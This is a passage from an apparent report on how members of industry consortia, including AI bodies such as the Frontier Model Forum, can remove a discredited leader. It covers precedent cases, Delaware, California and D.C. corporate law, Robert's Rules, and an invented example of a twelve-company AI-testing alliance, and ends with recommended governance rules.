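| CBI, 2023 | Allegations of sexual misconduct | Large member companies, mostly after the dismissal | Nearly half of subscriptions within two years | Dismissed by the board ten days before the main walkout | His successor was still in post in August 2026 |
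| Web Summit, 2023 | The chief executive's post about Israel | Sponsors, speakers and investors | Not public | Resigned about a week after the post | Returned in April 2024 |
| Free Software Foundation, 2021 | Stallman's return to the board | Red Hat, some senior staff and allied groups | A small share of income | Stayed | Still a director in 2025 |
| Alan Turing Institute, 2025 | A dispute over priorities, and staff distrust | The government threatened to, but had not yet done so | £100 million of core funding at risk | Resigned about two months after the minister's letter | The institute began looking for a successor |
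| Partnership on AI, 2020 | Civil society's lack of influence | Access Now | One of more than 100 members | Stayed at the time | Replaced by the end of 2021, with no known connection |
| Coalition for Health AI, 2025 | An attack by federal officials | Microsoft and Amazon | Not public | Stayed | Still in post in February 2026 |

Two of the six leaders left their posts after backers had quit or threatened to withhold money, but that one-in-three rate probably overstates how often such pressure works. Journalists covered these cases because famous companies or people were involved. When a mid-sized company quietly lets its membership lapse over a chair's conduct, nobody reports it, and in most such cases the chair presumably stays.

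Counting only public departures can also understate members' influence, because a successful threat to leave never has to be carried out. If three large members privately tell a board that they will leave unless the chair does, and the chair then resigns, citing other projects, outsiders will see no protest and no member leaving. Something like this may have happened at the CBI in early April 2023, when at least one member was openly considering leaving before the board dismissed Danker. But the directors already had the results of an investigation and might well have dismissed him without that pressure. Grasso's resignation from the New York Stock Exchange is just as hard to attribute to a single pressure.

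The cases suggest that leaders are safer when their organisations have other backers who have no quarrel with them. Stallman and Anderson had such backers, and both kept their positions. Innes, by contrast, had one dominant funder, and Cosgrave had a conference opening in three weeks with gaps in the programme. Four cases are too few to prove this, but before resigning, a company could reasonably check who would still be paying the consortium the following year and whether they want the leader to go.

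None of these six bodies had a leader whose employer could replace the lost funding. If a large AI developer employs a consortium's leader, departures might have even less effect than Red Hat's did on Stallman.

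## What members can do when the rules name no removal process

When a consortium's bylaws do not say how to remove a discredited leader, members' options depend on whether the consortium is incorporated. If it is a corporation, state law supplies a removal procedure, which is often simpler than the ones lawyers write into bylaws. If it was never incorporated, members have to rely on contracts, trademarks and goodwill.

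### Delaware's default rule

Like many American companies and nonprofits, the Frontier Model Forum is a Delaware corporation. Under section 141(k) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote in director elections can remove any director, with or without cause. Few consortia have shares, but section 141(j) treats each membership as a share. The certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state, can change this. If it doesn't, then in a consortium with twelve voting members, seven can remove a director without proving misconduct.

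Calling a meeting could be difficult, because Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* gives that power only to the board and to anyone the certificate or bylaws name. Unless the certificate forbids it, section 228 lets seven of the twelve members approve the removal without a meeting by signing written consents and delivering them all within 60 days of the first. They must promptly notify the members who did not sign. In September 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, rejected a director's challenge to his removal by written consent, according to Delaware Litigation's *Section 225*. That case involved shareholders, but section 228 has a matching rule for members of nonprofits.

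A director removed this way may get no warning, and no hearing unless the members choose to offer one.

The default rule has exceptions. If directors' terms are staggered, so that only some seats come up each year, members can remove a director only for cause unless the certificate provides otherwise. If the certificate lets one class of members elect a particular director, only that class can remove the director without cause. The second exception could matter at the Frontier Model Forum, where each company appoints its own director. If the certificate treats each company as a class, the others can't remove that company's director without cause, though four of the six companies could probably still do so for misconduct.

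By default, Delaware directors can't remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* describes a 2010 case, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, in which the court also struck down a bylaw that would have reduced the size of the board. A nonprofit can opt out of the rule, but only in its certificate of incorporation. The charity in Potter Anderson's *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* had done this, and its bylaws let two-thirds of the board remove an elected director. A Delaware consortium that wants its board to be able to remove directors should check its certificate as well as its bylaws.

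Richards, Layton & Finger's *Frechter v. Zier* describes a case in which the court held invalid a company bylaw requiring more than a majority of shares to remove a director. A nonprofit that wants to require a two-thirds member vote for removal would also be safer putting that rule in its certificate of incorporation.

Officers are easier to remove. Under section 142, the bylaws or the board set how long officers serve. The section has no rule on who dismisses them, but a board that sets an officer's term can normally end it.

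Any member or director can ask the Court of Chancery to rule on whether a removal was valid. The court itself has little power to remove a director. Under section 225(c), it can do so only if the director has already been convicted of a felony connected with their duties, or a court has already ruled that they were disloyal to the corporation. It must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. Fox Rothschild reported that in 2012 the court dismissed a claim that it had an inherent power to remove a director.

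### California and the District of Columbia

California has separate rules for charities and mutual benefit corporations, the usual form for a trade association. Under Section 7222, which FindHOALaw reproduces, a majority of all members can remove a director without cause if the corporation has fewer than 50 members. A consortium with twelve members would again need seven votes.

California's courts can do more than Delaware's. Under *Corporations Code section 7223*, as published by Public.Law, a court can remove a director for fraud, dishonesty or gross abuse of authority without an earlier conviction or judgment, and bar them from re-election for a time. A single director or a group of members can bring the case, and 20 members are always enough in a corporation with fewer than 5,000 votes. However, the conduct must have been "with reference to the corporation", so the provision might not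 cover a chair who misled a regulator about their employer's product.

The District of Columbia, where many trade associations have their offices, makes it easiest for unhappy members to act. D.C. Code's *Nonprofit Corporations* lets members with a tenth of the votes demand a special meeting. In a consortium of twelve companies, two would be enough. If the corporation doesn't send out notice within 30 days, a member who signed the demand can ask a court to order the meeting. Seven of the twelve make a quorum, and a motion passes if more members vote for it than against, so four companies could remove a director at a meeting of seven. D.C. Code's *Removal of directors by members or other persons* requires the notice to state that removal is on the agenda, which would give the leader's allies time to organise.

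A D.C. board can dismiss an officer at any time, with or without cause. In California, officers serve at the pleasure of the board, according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 7213*. In both places, a dismissed officer keeps any rights under an employment contract.

| Default rule for a body with twelve voting members | Delaware | California (mutual benefit) | District of Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
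| Votes to remove an elected director without cause | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | More for than against, with at least 7 members present |
| Director's term if the rules set none | Until members elect a successor | One year | One year |
| When a court can remove a director | After a felony conviction or a judgment of disloyalty | Fraud, dishonesty or gross abuse of authority | Fraud, gross abuse of position or intentional harm |

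### Companies that are members in name only

Only members as the law defines them have all these powers, and many companies that call themselves members don't qualify. "Member" has a specific legal meaning in California nonprofit law, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* explains, and a nonprofit there doesn't have to have any members. Under Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5056*, a company is generally a member only if a specific provision of the articles or bylaws gives it a vote on directors or on a major decision such as a merger. A charity may still call its supporters members, according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5332*. A company's logo on the website and an annual invoice are therefore weak evidence that it is a member in the legal sense.

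The right to appoint a director is not enough to make a company a legal member in California either, under the same section of FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*. If the Frontier Model Forum moved there and each company's only right was to appoint one director, the Forum might have no legal members. D.C. law, by contrast, defines a member as anyone with a right under the articles or bylaws to "select or vote for" directors, so the same company could be a member there.

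If a corporation has no legal members, the power to remove directors usually passes to the board. In California, a majority of the directors in office can remove a colleague without cause. D.C. Code's *No requirement of members* lets the board act wherever the law would otherwise require a vote of members. The result is much the same in Delaware. Under Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, if the certificate and bylaws don't define membership, the members are whoever elects the board. Where directors choose their own successors, as the Partnership on AI's apparently do, the members would be the directors themselves.

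Even the rest of the board may be unable to remove a director whom the convening firm appointed. For California charities, Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5222* requires the appointing company's written consent before others can remove its director without cause.

An organisation's participants may hire lawyers to advise them on what they would gain from legal membership. ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, faced demands in 2015 to be more accountable to the groups that take part in it. Sidley and Adler & Colvin's *Member Rights Under California Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporation Law* explained what those groups would gain by becoming members, including the power to remove directors without cause. ICANN eventually gave them that power in its bylaws by having them jointly appoint the board, without making them members.

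Companies that do have votes are fairly well protected against losing them. In an opinion on the Delaware Courts website, a judge let a member of the Taipei American School Foundation pursue a claim that a charter amendment had unlawfully taken away members' votes on the bylaws. Under the D.C. Code, the board of an organization with voting members can't by itself change the bylaws to require cause for removing a director.

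### Robert's Rules of Order

Many American associations adopt *Robert's Rules of Order* as their manual for running meetings. It applies only if the consortium has adopted it, and the law and the bylaws override it.

Under the current edition, from 2020, the procedure for removing an elected officer can depend on one word. If the officer's term under the bylaws is two years "or until" a successor is elected, members can end it early by an ordinary motion. The motion needs a majority of votes cast if members had notice of it. Without notice, it needs either two-thirds of votes cast or a majority of the whole membership. If nine of twelve companies vote, the motion needs five votes with notice and six without. If the bylaws use "and until" or set only a fixed term, members must show cause and hold a formal hearing. Drafters probably choose between the two phrases without thinking about removal.

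The manual has no special motion of no confidence. Its publishers advise that members may still pass one, but that it only expresses their opinion and doesn't remove anyone.

### Alliances without a legal entity

An unincorporated alliance may still have some legal existence. Independent Sector (2016) lists a Delaware statute on unincorporated nonprofit associations, and its guide to D.C. law lists one for D.C. Such laws can cover any group that has agreed, even informally, to pursue a common nonprofit purpose. The model law behind the D.C. statute requires members' approval to choose or dismiss a manager, unless the group's rules say otherwise.

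California's law on these groups also depends on who counts as a member. If a group's rules don't define membership, Public.Law's *CA Corp Code Section 18015* limits it to those with a right to help choose the managers or develop policy. A company on the steering committee would probably qualify, but one that only let the group use its name probably would not.

Few companies would want to test this in court, and they may not need to. A participation or funding agreement may let a company withdraw on notice, or may set standards for the convening firm's conduct. Members can take back their own names and logos, but if the convening firm owns the alliance's trademark, it can decide who speaks under that name, and departing members would have to find another. Officials, however, don't have to keep listening to the founder once most of the other companies have told them to contact someone else.

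### Nine substitutes for a removal vote

Members without a removal procedure can still put pressure on a leader in other ways, listed here from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Step | Who can start it | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint letter | Any member | A few signatures, specific questions and a deadline | The leader ignores it, or the signatories soften it until it asks for nothing |
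| Independent inquiry | The board, or members willing to pay | A budget, written terms and access to records | The leader's employer holds the records |
| Change of spokesperson | The board or steering committee | The leader's consent, or members ready to give officials another contact | Journalists keep calling the better-known person |
| Recusal | Any member can ask | The leader's consent, if no rule requires it | A colleague from the same company votes the same way |
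| No-confidence vote | Any member that can propose a motion | Usually a majority of votes cast | The leader stays, or wins narrowly and claims a mandate |
| Refusing to renew a term or contract | Whoever elects or employs the leader | An end date | There is no end date, or nobody else will stand |
| Refusing to approve the budget | Whoever approves spending | Enough votes to block it | The convening firm pays, or staff lose their jobs first |
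| Amending the bylaws | Members with votes, and sometimes the board | The majority set for amendments | The change doesn't affect the current term |
| Moving to a new body | Any group of members | Money, staff and a new name | Too few companies follow |

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. Twelve companies run an unincorporated alliance that tests AI agents. The convening firm pays half of the $4.4 million annual budget, and the other eleven pay $200,000 each. The founder, an executive at the convening firm, has always been chair and has no fixed term. The convening firm also employs the staff and owns the alliance's name. A two-page charter gives each company one vote and requires seven votes to approve a budget or amend the charter, but it has no removal clause.

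In March, a newspaper reports that the chair told a minister the alliance had cleared the convening firm's new agent, although the tests were still running. The chair calls the remark a slip of the tongue.

Five companies write to the chair privately. They ask the chair to send the minister a correction and explain the mistake within ten days. The chair sends the correction but no explanation, so the minister now has accurate information, but the companies still don't know whether the chair lied.

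The alliance has no board with a duty to investigate, so nobody can order an inquiry. The five companies can still hire a retired judge to run one for $60,000, or $12,000 each. The convening firm refuses to release the chair's emails, but some of the other companies ran the tests in their own laboratories, so they have the logs and copies of whatever they sent to the chair. Members of a technical consortium may often hold more of the evidence than they realise.

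While the judge works, the companies ask the chair to let somebody else speak about test results, and to stay out of decisions about the inquiry and the convening firm's products. The chair refuses both requests. The companies can work around the first refusal by giving the minister's office another contact, but they can't do much about the second. Even in a corporation, the conflict-of-interest sections of the Delaware and D.C. codes mainly protect deals that disinterested directors have approved, and don't require leaders to sit out a vote on their own future.

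In May the judge finds that a laboratory had emailed the chair on the morning of the meeting to say that the tests needed two more weeks. The members pass a no-confidence motion by seven to three, with two abstentions. The chair stays, as Jean Innes did for months after the staff letter at the Alan Turing Institute, but the seven critics now know from the vote that they have enough votes to amend the charter. They should have counted their support privately first, because a chair who survived by one vote could have presented the result as an endorsement, as the CBI did with its confidence vote.

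The chair has no fixed term, so the critics can't wait for one to expire. Incorporation would have helped. If a corporation's rules don't set a director's term, it is one year in D.C. and in California, where the usual maximum is four years, according to FindLaw. A founder who had sat on such a board for six years without an election would still be a director only because nobody had chosen a successor. In Delaware, any member can ask the court to order an election if the board has missed the election date in the bylaws.

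The next budget vote is not until January, and even then a refusal to pay might not be enough. If the seven critics withheld their $1.4 million, the convening firm and the other four companies could still contribute $3 million, about two-thirds of the old budget. The critics would do better to approve three months of spending that covered the staff but not the chair's travel and events.

Amending the charter is quicker. Seven votes can add a one-year term for the chair and set an election for June. A corporation might not be able to move so fast. In D.C., shortening directors' terms doesn't affect those already in office, but if the bylaws name someone as a director, an amendment deleting the name removes them. In Delaware, *Kurtz v. Holbrook* shows that courts may strike down a bylaw that would push directors out indirectly.

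The convening firm replies that it never agreed to an elected chair, and threatens to leave with the name, the staff and half the budget. The seven critics now have to work out whether they could manage alone. At current fees they would have $1.4 million, less than a third of the old budget. If all eleven companies moved to a new body, they would have $2.2 million and would need to double their fees to $400,000 each to match the old budget. They could copy any testing software with an open licence, and an existing foundation could quickly give them a legal home, but they would have to hire staff and explain the new name to every ministry.

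The convening firm would be worse off, though, because it would still own the alliance's name but would be its only member, and no minister would treat its test results as the industry's. The firm therefore has a strong reason to offer another executive as chair before June if most of the eleven are plainly ready to move. If only three or four are ready, the founder will probably stay.

### Rules worth adopting in advance

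A fixed term would have helped these companies most. With an election every January, seven votes could have replaced the chair. The UK Corporate Governance Code (2024), which companies in London's main listing categories must follow or explain why they don't, calls for yearly re-election of every director. It also sets nine years on the board as the normal limit for a chair. A consortium could reasonably set a lower limit, perhaps four years, since its chair has less to learn than the chair of a large company. The drawback is that members sometimes lose a good chair early.

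The chair should also come from outside the convening firm, and ideally from outside all the members. The UK code requires a company's chair to be independent when appointed, though the evidence that this improves results is weak. *Meta-Analytic Reviews of Board Composition, Leadership Structure, and Financial Performance* (Dalton and colleagues, 1998) combined many earlier studies and found no consistent link between a company's financial performance and whether it separated the roles of chair and chief executive. But a consortium needs an independent chair so that a member firm can't protect its own employee. In the invented alliance, the chair's employer held the emails, the staff and half the money, which would not have protected an outsider.

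A cap on any one company's share of the funding would directly limit the alliance's financial dependence on that company, but it would be expensive for the other members. With a 25% cap and an unchanged budget of $4.4 million, the convening firm would pay $1.1 million and the other eleven companies $300,000 each, 50% more than before. If those eleven refused to pay more, the budget would have to fall to about $2.9 million. A new alliance may be unable to start on those terms, so the charter could phase in the cap over three years.

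No governance code seems to set such a cap for consortia. The closest comparison may be the international ethics code for accountants, which requires safeguards when one major audit client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees two years in a row. There is also some evidence that varied funding makes an organisation more stable. *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (Carroll and Stater, 2009) found that US nonprofits with more diverse income had less volatile revenue.

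Published conflict disclosures are the easiest of these rules to adopt and probably the weakest alone. Board members of UK public bodies declare their interests in public registers. But in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosure can backfire. In their experiment, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more for high guesses exaggerated more when they disclosed this, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough. A consortium should therefore link each disclosure to a consequence, such as recusal from votes on the chair.
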